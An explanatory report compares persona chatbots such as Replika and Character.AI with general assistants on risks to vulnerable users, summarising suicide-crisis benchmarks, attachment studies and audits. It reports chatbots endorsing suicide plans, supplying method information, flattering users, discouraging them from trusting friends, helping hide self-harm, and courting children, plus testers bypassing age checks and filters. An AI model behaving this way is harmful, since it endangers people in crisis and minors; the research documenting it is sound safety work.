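# Persona products and general assistants: which kind of training puts vulnerable users at more risk?

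## What separates a persona product from a general assistant?

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The well-known ones now run on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to produce plausible text of their own. Companies sell chatbots in two main ways. A *persona product* is a chatbot sold as a character, friend, partner or role-play partner. The most common type is the companion app, such as Replika, which gives each user one long-term companion. Character.AI offers a public catalogue of characters written by its users. A *general assistant* is a chatbot sold to help with any task. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

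People have come to harm while using both persona products and general assistants, and families have brought wrongful-death suits against Character.AI and against OpenAI. A product that plays a lover or a best friend may do more damage than one that helps with spreadsheets. This is harder to test than it looks, because a product's label is a poor guide to how it was trained.

### How a chatbot is made

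The developer begins with *pretraining*. The network processes text from websites, books and computer code, and at each point it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, often many billions of them, to give a higher probability to the token that came next. After trillions of these predictions, the developer has a base model, which can continue almost any text, such as a medical leaflet or a love letter, in the same style. A base model has no settled character, but it has learned patterns from which many different characters could be formed.

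*Instruction tuning* trains the base model to answer requests. People write sample requests with good replies, and the model trains on these as before, by predicting the next token. Afterwards, it tends to answer a question, whereas the base model might have produced a list of further questions.

The next stage is training on preferences. The model writes two or more replies to the same message, and a person, or often another model, picks the better one. A second network, the preference model, learns to predict these picks, and the developer trains the chatbot towards replies that the preference model scores highly. *Helpfulness training* is further training that rewards answers which people, or models standing in for them, judge helpful. It carries a known risk of *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests), because people tend to pick replies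 that agree with them.

*Persona fine-tuning* is further training that gives a model a particular character, role or emotional style. Developers can do this with existing methods, by training the model on dialogues in the character's voice or by rewarding replies that stay in character. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2025) report in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms* that developers of sites like Character.AI sometimes train a model from scratch, but more often tune an existing general model for a consistent persona and for less restricted dialogue, including sexual dialogue.

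The remaining steps don't change the model's internal numbers. The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the operator puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. On a character platform, much of each character has to come from written text like this, because one platform can list hundreds of thousands of characters and could hardly train a separate model for each. The system prompt is part of the *product layer*, which is everything around the model, including memory of earlier chats, filters, age checks, notifications that prompt the user to return, and pop-ups with a crisis line number.

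The two kinds of product share pretraining and usually much of the later training. A start-up that builds its companion on a model another firm has already trained to be helpful inherits the effects of that training, including its flaws. The differences come later, in the character that the last rounds of training favour, the system prompt, and the rest of the product layer.

### Why the line between them is blurred

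A helpful assistant is itself a trained character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes how the company added "character training" to its Claude 3 model. Researchers listed traits, including curiosity and a readiness to disagree. Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked its replies by how well they fit the traits. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings. This is preference training that judges replies by their fit with a character instead of their helpfulness, and it counts as persona fine-tuning by the definition above.

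Persona products and general assistants differ in character. One of the traits Anthropic lists for Claude is wanting a warm relationship with people while making clear that they "shouldn't come to see our relationship as more than it is". Anthropic also calls an excessive desire to be engaging an undesirable trait. A company that sells companionship has an obvious reason to train for the opposite on both points. Still, an assistant with no personality doesn't seem to be available. In *The persona selection model*, Anthropic describes human-like behaviour as the default result of its training and adds that it would not know how to train an assistant without it. Lambert, who teaches a course on this branch of training, treats character as both something users enjoy and a hazard, and gives the example of children becoming addicted.

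It can be hard to tell from outside what character a model was trained to have. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document that was not in its system prompt and appeared to come from training. Anthropic later published a constitution for Claude, which describes the character it aims for. Most makers of companion apps publish nothing comparable, so outsiders often can't tell whether an app's devoted girlfriend character comes from training or from written instructions.

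General assistants also offer personas. In August 2025 OpenAI added preset personalities to ChatGPT's settings, so users could choose a drier or more sympathetic manner. Meta, whose assistant is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, lets people create characters there and publish them for others. In July 2025 xAI added animated companions to Grok, including a flirtatious young woman called Ani. Grok with Ani switched on can reasonably be called a persona product, and it runs inside a general assistant.

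Users also blur the distinction. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people who use Replika and ChatGPT, found that some used Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), people brought general models their distress, their coping strategies and their questions about the meaning of life. Some users create a persona themselves. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), Elon University's national survey of American adults, covered people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, most of them on ChatGPT. Of these, 19% had given their chatbot a name, including one who called ChatGPT "Bestie", and 16% had customised its personality.

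Even researchers who want to distinguish persona products from general assistants have trouble doing so consistently. *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*, an article from California's school boards association (CSBA), describes an April 2025 assessment by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and media, and a Stanford University laboratory. The assessment set "social AI companions" apart from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by their primary purpose. But Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that in a survey Common Sense Media began the same month, ChatGPT and Claude could count as companions if teenagers used them that way. The survey found that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, according to Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. Because that figure measures a kind of use,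 it is a poor guide to how many teenagers have opened Replika.

### The harms, and who is exposed to them

Three harms appear in the evidence on both kinds of product. One is *harmful attachment*, a bond with a chatbot that displaces other people, or causes distress or loss of control over use. Fondness alone doesn't qualify. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges the bond by its quality, not its strength. Turning to a chatbot for comfort is emotional reliance, which becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive or exclusive, or when the user starts to hand over important judgements. The paper counts the consequences separately, as relational harm. In chats donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, 63.2% of conversations contained at least one behaviour linked to overreliance, while 10.5% showed observable harm. The donors were volunteers and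 the researchers excluded pure role-play, so neither rate can be generalised to all users. Still, the gap between the rates is a good reason not to assume that every devoted user has been harmed.

A *boundary failure* occurs when a chatbot takes a role it should not take with a particular user, such as a minor's lover, a licensed therapist or a sole confidant. Whether a role is acceptable depends largely on the user. A romantic scene that may be harmless with an adult who asked for it is not harmless with a 14-year-old. In the assessment that CSBA describes, testers easily drew companion chatbots into sexual role-play. When testers said their real friends were worried about them, the chatbots discouraged them from listening to those friends.

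*Crisis handling* is whether a chatbot detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, avoids making it worse and directs the person to help. A product can do only part of this, for instance by showing a hotline number and then going back to discussing methods. The harms also make one another worse. For example, someone who confides only in a chatbot will probably be talking to it when a crisis comes.

A *vulnerable user* is a person at raised risk of harm from a conversation, such as a minor or someone suicidal, delusional, bereaved or isolated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites platform data in which about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure does not measure whether ChatGPT contributed to those signs.

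Vulnerable people may also be more likely to bring their troubles to a chatbot. In Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 45% of young AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never felt lonely. A survey by the Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, found that students who turn to AI in distress report more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), Kayla Anderson, the foundation's head of research, says the data can't show which came first. Anne Maheux, a psychologist who wasn't involved in the project, told NPR that early data from other researchers suggest that each influences the other.

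### How many people use each kind for support

Only a minority of adults use chatbots for emotional reasons, but that is still a large number of people. In February 2026, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that about one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots.

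Figures for young people vary much more. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 and found that 12% had used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. According to Nelson Voice's *Study of nearly 40,000 Ontario students found that about 1 in 5*, 21% of 39,761 Ontario pupils had asked a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships. Common Sense Media reported that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17, or about a third of all children that age, had discussed feelings or problems with AI. In the Jed Foundation's survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents used AI for schoolwork and also used it as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

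Much of this spread probably comes from the wording. NPR spoke to a 15-year-old who was stressed before a chemistry test and kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK, but he might not call that emotional support. The sample matters too. The 5,500 students in The Jed Foundation's *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled with the foundation, so they may not be representative of the country. In the Common Sense Media survey, only 5% of children would go to a chatbot first with their feelings, although the figure rises to 14% among those who are often lonely.

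Surveys tend to ask about products and purposes separately, so we have to combine several to estimate which products people use for emotional support. Far more people use ChatGPT than Character.AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Among teenagers, the shares were 59% and 9% in the late-2025 figures reported in Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. An Elon University survey comes closest to linking product and purpose. It found that 27% of adult internet users turn to AI for social, emotional or personal purposes, a broad category that includes entertainment. Of that group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, though not necessarily for those purposes. A survey of 13- to 24-year-olds by The Jed Foundation and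 Surgo Health, a research company, found that 12% had used generative AI for their mental health. Of those, 69% had used tools not designed for it, a category that includes companion apps as well as ChatGPT.

In Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026), 35% of adults had tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 3% for Character.AI and 4% for companionship of any kind in other surveys, unless many respondents think of ChatGPT as a companion app, as some surely do.

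Most emotional conversations with chatbots probably take place on general assistants, but persona products are also heavily used. They have fewer users, but those users come back often. Wei and colleagues list JanitorAI, a character platform many people have never heard of, at 102.8 million visits a month.

### Three explanations for the risk

If one kind of product fails vulnerable users more often, the cause could lie in the product category, in training objectives that both kinds share, or in the product layer. Each explanation predicts different results.

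If the product category is to blame, the harm comes from making a chatbot into a friend or lover. Wei and colleagues suspect something similar, that tuning a model for persona and looser dialogue can weaken its original safeguards. If so, persona products should do worse than general assistants when a *simulated user* (a model or researcher playing a person with a set profile) sends the same messages to both. Giving an assistant's model a companion's character should also make that model do worse.

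The risk may instead come from *shared training objectives*. Both kinds of product can learn from what people approve of, and a reply that pleases a despairing or deluded person now may be bad for them later. If this is the main cause, the persona mostly changes the tone of the failure. General assistants should then fail in the same ways as companions, and stronger training on approval should make either of them worse.

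Products also differ in their *product layer*, the features and controls an operator builds around the model. Two firms could run the same model, one with an age check and a crisis pop-up, the other with nightly messages from a girlfriend persona saying she misses the user. If the controls matter most, failures should fall when an operator changes them but not the model, and two companion apps might differ from each other as much as either does from ChatGPT.

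All of these explanations could be partly true, but the effects of the product layer and the persona are hard to separate. The system prompt is part of the product layer, but on a character platform it also defines much of the persona, so an experiment that swaps the prompt changes both. Separating them requires training experiments that change the character inside the model while keeping the prompt fixed. Persona products may also simply attract more people who are already in trouble. Testing every product with the same simulated users can rule out that explanation, which counting harmed users can't do.

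### What "more risk" can mean

Which kind of product looks worse can depend on whether we measure risk per conversation, risk per user or total harm. The numbers below are invented. They cover one year and count only personal conversations, meaning those about feelings, relationships or distress.

| | Persona product | General assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 100 million |
| Personal conversations per user | 200 | 10 |
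| Personal conversations in all | 200 million | 1 billion |
| Harmful conversations per million | 2 | 4 |
| Harmful conversations per million users | 400 | 40 |
| Harmful conversations in all | 400 | 4,000 |

Each conversation with the assistant here carries twice the risk of one with the persona product. A parent choosing between the two for a child should still worry more about the persona product, because its average user talks to it twenty times as often as the assistant's does and so runs ten times the risk. A health ministry would look at the bottom row and start with the assistant.

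The choice of denominator can also flip a ranking. Suppose each of the assistant's users has 90 further conversations a year about recipes, homework and code, none of them harmful. Across all conversations, the assistant's rate drops from 4 per million to 0.4. If the persona product's users talk only about personal matters, the assistant now looks five times safer, although nobody is any safer. A low failure rate over all of ChatGPT's traffic is therefore compatible with a poor record among the people who turn to it in despair.

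Risk per conversation is the natural measure of training's effects because it holds the user and the message fixed while the model varies. It suits crisis handling well, since a bad reply to a suicidal message is bad on its own, but it suits attachment much less. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviours linked to overreliance in only 9.8% of users' turns, scattered through otherwise ordinary talk. A single supportive reply can be sound even when a thousand of them help to displace the user's other relationships, and detecting that harm requires following the same user over weeks or months.

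## Which handles a suicidal crisis worse?

Persona products handle a suicidal crisis much worse than general assistants in tests that put the same situations to both. But Grok, a general assistant, has done about as badly as a companion app on some measures. The assistants that respond well to an open statement of suicidal intent do noticeably worse when the signs are indirect.

Early tests covered only companion apps. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, describes an experiment in which researchers sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five of these apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Nobody had sent the same messages to a general assistant, so the experiment couldn't show whether the apps' role as companions contributed to the poor replies.

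### The same six users on every product

The most detailed direct comparison is MIRROR-Eval, described in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026). Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each on eight chatbot configurations. Four were persona products: Replika, and Character.AI's default model playing a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader". The others were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in their default modes. The researchers used the public interfaces, so they tested each product as ordinary users meet it, including its filters and hidden instructions.

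The simulated users were a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. A Google language model played each user from a written profile that drew on a Singaporean study of suicide deaths and a clinical checklist of warning signs. Every profile had an *ideation* stage, in which the user had thoughts of dying but no specific plan, and a *planning* stage, in which the user described a method, the means or a time. Each chatbot configuration had ten conversations with each user at each stage, for 120 per configuration and 960 in total.

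Another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, then marked each chatbot turn in the transcripts for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones include supplying information about methods, endorsing a plan, presenting death as peaceful, shaming the user, claiming to replace professional care, and presenting the chatbot as better than the user's human relationships. A turn can receive several marks. The main measure is the share of conversations with five or more harmful marks. Some of the averages below combine counts that the paper gives separately for each stage.

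| Configuration | Sold as | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours | Average harmful behaviours per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | Persona product | 92.5% | 15.1 |
| Character.AI, bully cheerleader | Persona product | 86.7% | 17.4 |
| Character.AI, best friend | Persona product | 85.0% | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | General assistant | 82.5% | 12.0 |
| Replika | Persona product | 76.7% | 12.0 |
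| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General assistant | 35.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | General assistant | 16.7% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General assistant | 10.0% | 1.4 |

Even the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude, showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations, although it was usually an isolated one.

The gap is widest on referral. A conversation counted as including a referral if, at any point in its 20 turns, the chatbot gave a crisis line or other source of help, or treated the disclosure as urgent and directed the user to emergency support. At ideation, persona products referred users in 5.4% of conversations (13 of 240) and general assistants in 82.9% (199 of 240). At planning, when the user had described a plan, the shares rose to 17.9% and 96.7%.

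In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), who work for the American text-message counseling service Crisis Text Line, treat giving out a crisis line's number as the bare minimum. Most companion conversations in MIRROR-Eval didn't meet that minimum. The paper also cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None of them reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals, and some had found the referral itself distressing.

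A warm tone was a poor guide to safety. In one conversation, a widow said she was about to act on her suicide plan, and Replika replied with what amounted to an affectionate good night. Character.AI's therapist, by contrast, mocked and blamed a middle-aged man for his suicidal thoughts.

### What Grok does to a claim about categories

Liao and colleagues report an average of 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation for the persona products and 5.0 for the four general assistants. Grok raises the assistants' average well above what is typical of the group. It averaged 12.0, the same as Replika, which leaves an average of about 2.7 for the other three assistants.

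Compared with the other three assistants, the persona products look worse than they do in the headline ratio, with between five and six times as many harmful behaviours. But being a general assistant evidently doesn't make a product safe. Grok's average is more than eight times Claude's, a much bigger difference than the one between the two categories. Knowing only that a product is a general assistant is therefore a rather poor guide to how it will treat a suicidal user.

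Grok counts as a general assistant here because the researchers tested it in its default mode, although xAI also offers animated companions inside it. If we reclassified assistants as persona products whenever they behaved badly, we couldn't use the category to predict behavior.

The paper's detailed counts support the category claim better than its totals, which give every behaviour equal weight. In the totals, an offer to be the user's main support at any hour counts as much as help with a plan. About two-thirds of the behaviours marked against Grok at the planning stage were for taking the place of professional care or of other people. Three other behaviours further an attempt more directly: presenting suicide as peaceful or normal, moving a plan forward, and supplying information about methods. At the planning stage, these three together occurred about 1.3 times per conversation with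 Grok, 0.9 times with Gemini, 0.3 times with Claude and almost never with GPT-5.5, compared with 3.7 to 6.2 times for the four persona configurations. On these most serious failures, the persona configurations did clearly worse than the assistants, including Grok. The difference appears only when the user has a plan, because these behaviours were rare in every system at the ideation stage.

### From thinking about suicide to planning it

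Most of the assistants' scores held steady or improved as the danger became more concrete. The share of GPT-5.5 conversations with five or more harmful behaviours fell from 23.3% at ideation to 10.0% at planning. Gemini's share also fell, but Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%.

The persona products also got worse as the crisis progressed. Replika's average tripled, from 6.0 harmful behaviours per conversation to 18.0, and the best friend's doubled, from 10.6 to 21.2. Across all four configurations, the average rose from about 10.9 to 19.2. The *share* of bad conversations changed less because it was already high, and because a conversation with six harmful behaviours counts the same as one with 18. The rise in harmful behaviours is awkward for one of the paper's main claims, stated in the abstract, that companion harm is "structural and crisis-agnostic". A reader could easily take this to mean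 that the harm doesn't depend on how far the crisis has gone.

The kind of harm also changed. Shaming became rarer, but claims to replace professional care nearly tripled, and 170 of the 240 planning conversations contained at least one of the three gravest behaviours. In one of them, Character.AI's content filter intervened only at turn 18, after the user had been discussing a plan for most of the conversation, and the harmful replies resumed a turn later. The companions did less harm at planning than at ideation with only one simulated user, the 26-year-old woman. Liao and colleagues do not explain why.

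In the conclusion, "crisis-agnostic" means more narrowly that whether a companion recognised the crisis had no bearing on how safely it behaved. This is more plausible, and recognition did no good in the case of the mocking therapist, but the claim is still stronger than the published figures support. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations at ideation but in only 16.7% to 28.3% at planning, and their harmful behaviour increased at the same time. The paper also contrasts companions with assistants, for which recognition and safety supposedly go together. But the correlation it reports for assistants is weak, at -0.165, where -1 would mean that better recognition always went with less harm. Grok recognised the crisis in 85.0% of conversations and behaved badly in nearly as many.

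The paper cautions that all the comparisons between stages could be skewed, because the judge may react more strongly to explicit talk of suicide, or the simulated users may behave differently once they have a plan. Either could inflate the counts at the planning stage. But neither easily explains why the same judge found *less* harm at that stage from GPT-5.5 and Gemini in conversations with the same simulated users.

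### How far to trust the gap

MIRROR-Eval covers only two companion companies, and three of its four persona configurations come from one of them. Giving each company equal weight lowers the average only slightly, from 15.1 to about 14.1. A larger problem is that hundreds of companion apps exist, and the rest may not resemble these two. The comparison of the three characters is relevant to whether the character or the underlying model matters more, which a later section discusses.

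The judge, GPT-5.4, is another weak point. Six experts reviewed the behaviour definitions, but the paper reports no check of the model's labels against human ones. Only two-thirds of the experts agreed with the original definition of substituting for professional care, the behaviour that rose most at the planning stage, and the team then revised the rubric. An OpenAI model might also favour OpenAI's products, although it ranked Anthropic's Claude above GPT-5.5. A bias that Zuromski and colleagues describe may be more serious. When researchers asked chatbots to rate replies to suicidal people, the chatbots overrated warm and validating replies that experts in suicide judged inappropriate. If GPT-5.4 has the same tendency, it has probably missed some harm in friendly replies, whichever product wrote them.

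The test's user profiles reflect Singapore, which has four official languages and Singlish, a local colloquial English. A smaller company's model could plausibly handle Singlish worse than a leading laboratory's, which would make the companions look worse in this test than in one with American users.

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues tested 15 companion chatbots and ten general assistants, chosen from the most visited. One researcher played a teenager in three situations adapted from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each.

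| Paediatricians' rating | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Response appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Recognised the need for more care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11.1% | 73.3% |
| Response empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |

So the gap also appears with human raters, American teaching cases and many more companion products. The referral rates are also very close, with the companions in MIRROR-Eval referring users in 11.7% of conversations across both stages. The empathy result is surprising because companies market companions on emotional connection, yet the paediatricians found the assistants more than twice as likely to show empathy. The study also found that all ten assistants had rules on self-harm content, compared with only seven of the 15 companions.

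The study's evidence on suicide is limited to 25 conversations, one per chatbot, although ratings were similar in all three situations. The researchers analysed the data between March and July 2025, so the products may have changed since. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Brewster cautions that the team didn't compare the chatbots with real clinicians, which makes it hard to say how good even the better replies were.

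Neither study can explain the gap. Liao and colleagues say their data can't determine whether the failures come from system prompts, training, product design or other controls. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, isolates part of the answer. The researchers put 30 questions about suicide to five general models, 100 times each, through both the ordinary consumer websites and the API, the programming interface that developers use to build a company's model into their own products.

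The researchers counted how often the models directly answered questions. When clinicians had rated a question as very high risk, the models answered directly in 24.8% of attempts through the API and 4.6% through the websites. For high-risk questions, the rates were 80.1% and 48.4%. A direct answer isn't always bad (telling someone who asks for advice to call a crisis line counts as direct), and Gemini overall gave slightly more of them on its website. But the controls ought to prevent answers to the riskiest questions, and much of that prevention evidently happens outside the model.

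Some start-ups build companions on another firm's model. They get the model without the safeguards of the firm's own website, and have to add their own. Such a companion could handle a crisis worse than ChatGPT even if nobody had trained it to play a character. Cantor and colleagues tested no companions, so missing safeguards are a possible but undemonstrated cause of the gap.

### When nobody says the word

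The simulated users in MIRROR-Eval voice suicidal thoughts at both stages, but real people often don't. They may hint, mention different signs on different days, or ask a factual question that sounds harmless unless one remembers that they have just lost their job. Zuromski and colleagues consider hints and gradual disclosure typical of how adolescents talk about suicide. They also cite a test in which chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to indirect messages like the factual question.

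General assistants handle open statements about suicide or self-harm much better than hints. For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media and psychiatrists from Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 mental health conditions, using teen accounts where a company offered them. When a tester wrote a single explicit message about suicide or self-harm, the assistants generally took it seriously, gave a crisis line and urged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult.

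The general assistants did much worse in longer conversations. When a tester told ChatGPT outright that they were self-harming, it gave two crisis lines and offered to find local support. In another conversation, the tester only mentioned scratching as a way to cope, and later asked for help hiding the marks before swimming practice. ChatGPT helped. Common Sense Media calls such overlooked signs "missed breadcrumbs". It found Claude better than the others at connecting them, but still rated this kind of use an unacceptable risk for teenagers. Its assessment reports examples and general patterns but no failure rates, so it doesn't show how often these failures happen.

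Common Sense Media suspects that companies have trained their models heavily on obvious crisis messages. This would explain why an assistant can give a good answer to one sentence but lose track of the same problem over 20 minutes. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, the psychologist Danielle Schlosser points to another possible reason, sycophancy, which becomes dangerous when the user's goal is self-destructive.

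Schlosser co-founded mpathic, a company that tests AI models for psychological safety. In May 2026 it released a benchmark called mPACT. The suicide part consists of 300 role-played conversations of 10 to 15 turns, designed by 50 clinicians. According to mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), clinicians also scored the replies, which avoids relying on a model as judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score on suicide. GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harmful replies, but GeekWire reports that the evaluators found it was not always proactive enough. Gemini 2.5 Flash did well with obvious risk but less well with early warning signs.

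The models generally avoided harm on suicide, but one gave a user with suicidal thoughts dangerous details that it should have withheld. All the models did worse on eating disorders, where the danger can look like ordinary dieting. The company behind these findings discloses that it works for several leading AI laboratories, which is a reason for some caution about its favourable results.

An assistant can also fail by becoming distant. In Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees talked to a general-purpose model while role-playing fictional clients, who revealed one risk factor after another, such as a past attempt or a stay in a psychiatric hospital. The model became more withdrawn as they disclosed more. Counting harmful replies would miss much of this, because a distant reply may contain nothing harmful.

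General models again differ widely when the users are children. In *CAREBench*, Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) sent 500 single messages to seven models and found overall failure rates from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. These totals are weak evidence of how the models handle crises, because only four of the benchmark's 12 areas have a child as the user. The other eight involve people who want the model's help in harming a child, and GPT-5.4's high total comes largely from them.

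The results differ in the four areas with child users. Grok 4.1 was especially weak in all of them. GPT-5.5 failed on 39% of the messages involving major mental illness and 44% of those involving emotional dependency. Claude Fable 5 failed on 7% and 17%, and on 26% of the messages in which a child wanted it to replace a therapist. The researchers gave a Claude model 70% of the weight in the automated scoring because it best matched human ratings. But Claude models also came first in MIRROR-Eval, which used an OpenAI judge, and in mPACT, which used human clinicians, so a lenient judge is unlikely to be the main reason for their lead.

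None of these tests of subtle or scattered signs included a persona product. The direct comparisons therefore measure the two kinds largely where assistants are strongest, and the gap may well be narrower when the user only hints. There is little reason to expect it to disappear, since companions struggle even with direct statements, according to Zuromski and colleagues. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) rated 35.7% of Character.AI's replies to simulated users as harmful overall, and 60.3% of the replies that supported and mirrored a user who had voiced a risky intention. GPT-5.5, by contrast, became safer in MIRROR-Eval as the user became more explicit. A clear statement of danger seems to change how the better assistants respond but to have little effect on companions.

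### Real conversations

Simulated users can be more blunt or persistent than real ones, so the gap may not appear in ordinary use. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed about 47,000 turns of conversation between real people and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. They sorted user messages by the kind of vulnerability expressed and replies by type, and estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply.

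The chatbots differed mainly in style. When users described inner distress, GPT-4.1 offered practical advice more often than either companion, by 25 percentage points over Character.AI and 30 over Replika. Replika tended to ask questions and focus on the user's feelings. Character.AI's replies followed no single pattern, probably because its users create so many different characters.

Chu and colleagues found no sign of a similar referral gap. They put pushing back, setting a boundary and referring the user elsewhere into one category, and GPT-4.1 didn't reliably give more of these replies than Character.AI. When outside events had caused the distress, Character.AI gave them more often, by nine points, though that difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Over four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions. It also became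 more likely to set limits or refer them elsewhere when the distress was internal.

This is weak evidence against the simulated tests. Most distress isn't a suicidal crisis. The model that labelled the replies missed about two-thirds of those that pushed back or referred the user elsewhere. The GPT-4.1 users were volunteers in a controlled study, talking to an older model with a minimal system prompt, while the companion users had donated chats of their own choosing. Chu and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to the platforms alone. Still, the results are a reason not to assume the crisis findings apply to every conversation about distress.

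No one knows how people fare after using either kind of product in a crisis. Zuromski and colleagues found no study that followed young chatbot users over time to see whether the conversations changed their risk of suicide or their willingness to seek help.

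## Which crosses personal boundaries more often?

Persona products probably cross personal boundaries more often than general assistants, and the most serious failures in the published audits come from them. The evidence is weaker than for suicidal crises, because researchers have mostly tested the two kinds of product separately. They have checked companion apps for sexual content, lies about being human and pleas for the user to stay, but have tested assistants for milder behaviour, such as flattery and willingness to stand in for friends. None of the studies below sent the same boundary-testing messages to both.

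### Romance and sex with minors

Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) summarises the April 2025 assessments of Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and similar companion apps. The testers drew the companions into sexual role-play and easily got past the apps' age checks and the extra restrictions on Character.AI's teenage accounts. The summary doesn't give the number of tests or failures, so it is evidence of what these products would do when pushed, but not of how often they do it.

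ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* does count harmful replies. Researchers for this American campaign group, working with another, Heat Initiative, opened Character.AI accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15 and stated the child's age early in each conversation. They talked to 50 popular characters for 15 minutes each, then held longer conversations with 26 of them. In about 50 hours they logged 669 harmful replies, 296 of which they classed as grooming or sexual exploitation. In one conversation, a character presented as a 34-year-old art teacher swore a 12-year-old to secrecy and confessed romantic feelings for her. Character.AI's filter blocked the sexual scene the character then tried to begin, but it had not blocked any of the courtship that led up to the scene.

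The total of 669 doesn't show that an ordinary 14-year-old would meet a harmful reply every five minutes. The definition of grooming covered cuddling and excessive praise, and the researchers raised some of the sensitive topics themselves. They also dropped characters that gave only perfunctory replies, which left the most responsive ones. Both groups want Character.AI restricted to adults, and they tested no other product. The transcripts do show that the platform allowed adult characters to court children who had stated their age.

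With adults, much depends on whether the user wanted the sexual content. In *AICompanionBench*, Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma (2026) labelled about 48% of 2,123 Replika conversations from Reddit as sexual. But they had first screened the collection for conversations that looked unsafe, and their definition includes cases where the user raised the topic and Replika went along, so some of these users presumably got what they had asked for. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and found that some companions pushed sexual talk on users who didn't want it.

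The main benchmarks of attachment to general assistants exclude minors, so they can't show how an assistant responds when a child flirts with it. The best-known evidence about a company that makes general assistants concerns its rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, although it barred some explicitly sexual descriptions of them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them.

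The rules covered Meta's general assistant as well as the characters on its platforms. A company can therefore allow or forbid romantic conversations with children by editing its rules, and a general assistant has no built-in protection against them if the people who decide what counts as a good reply have approved them. We can't tell from the rules how often such conversations took place.

### Claiming to be human, or a clinician

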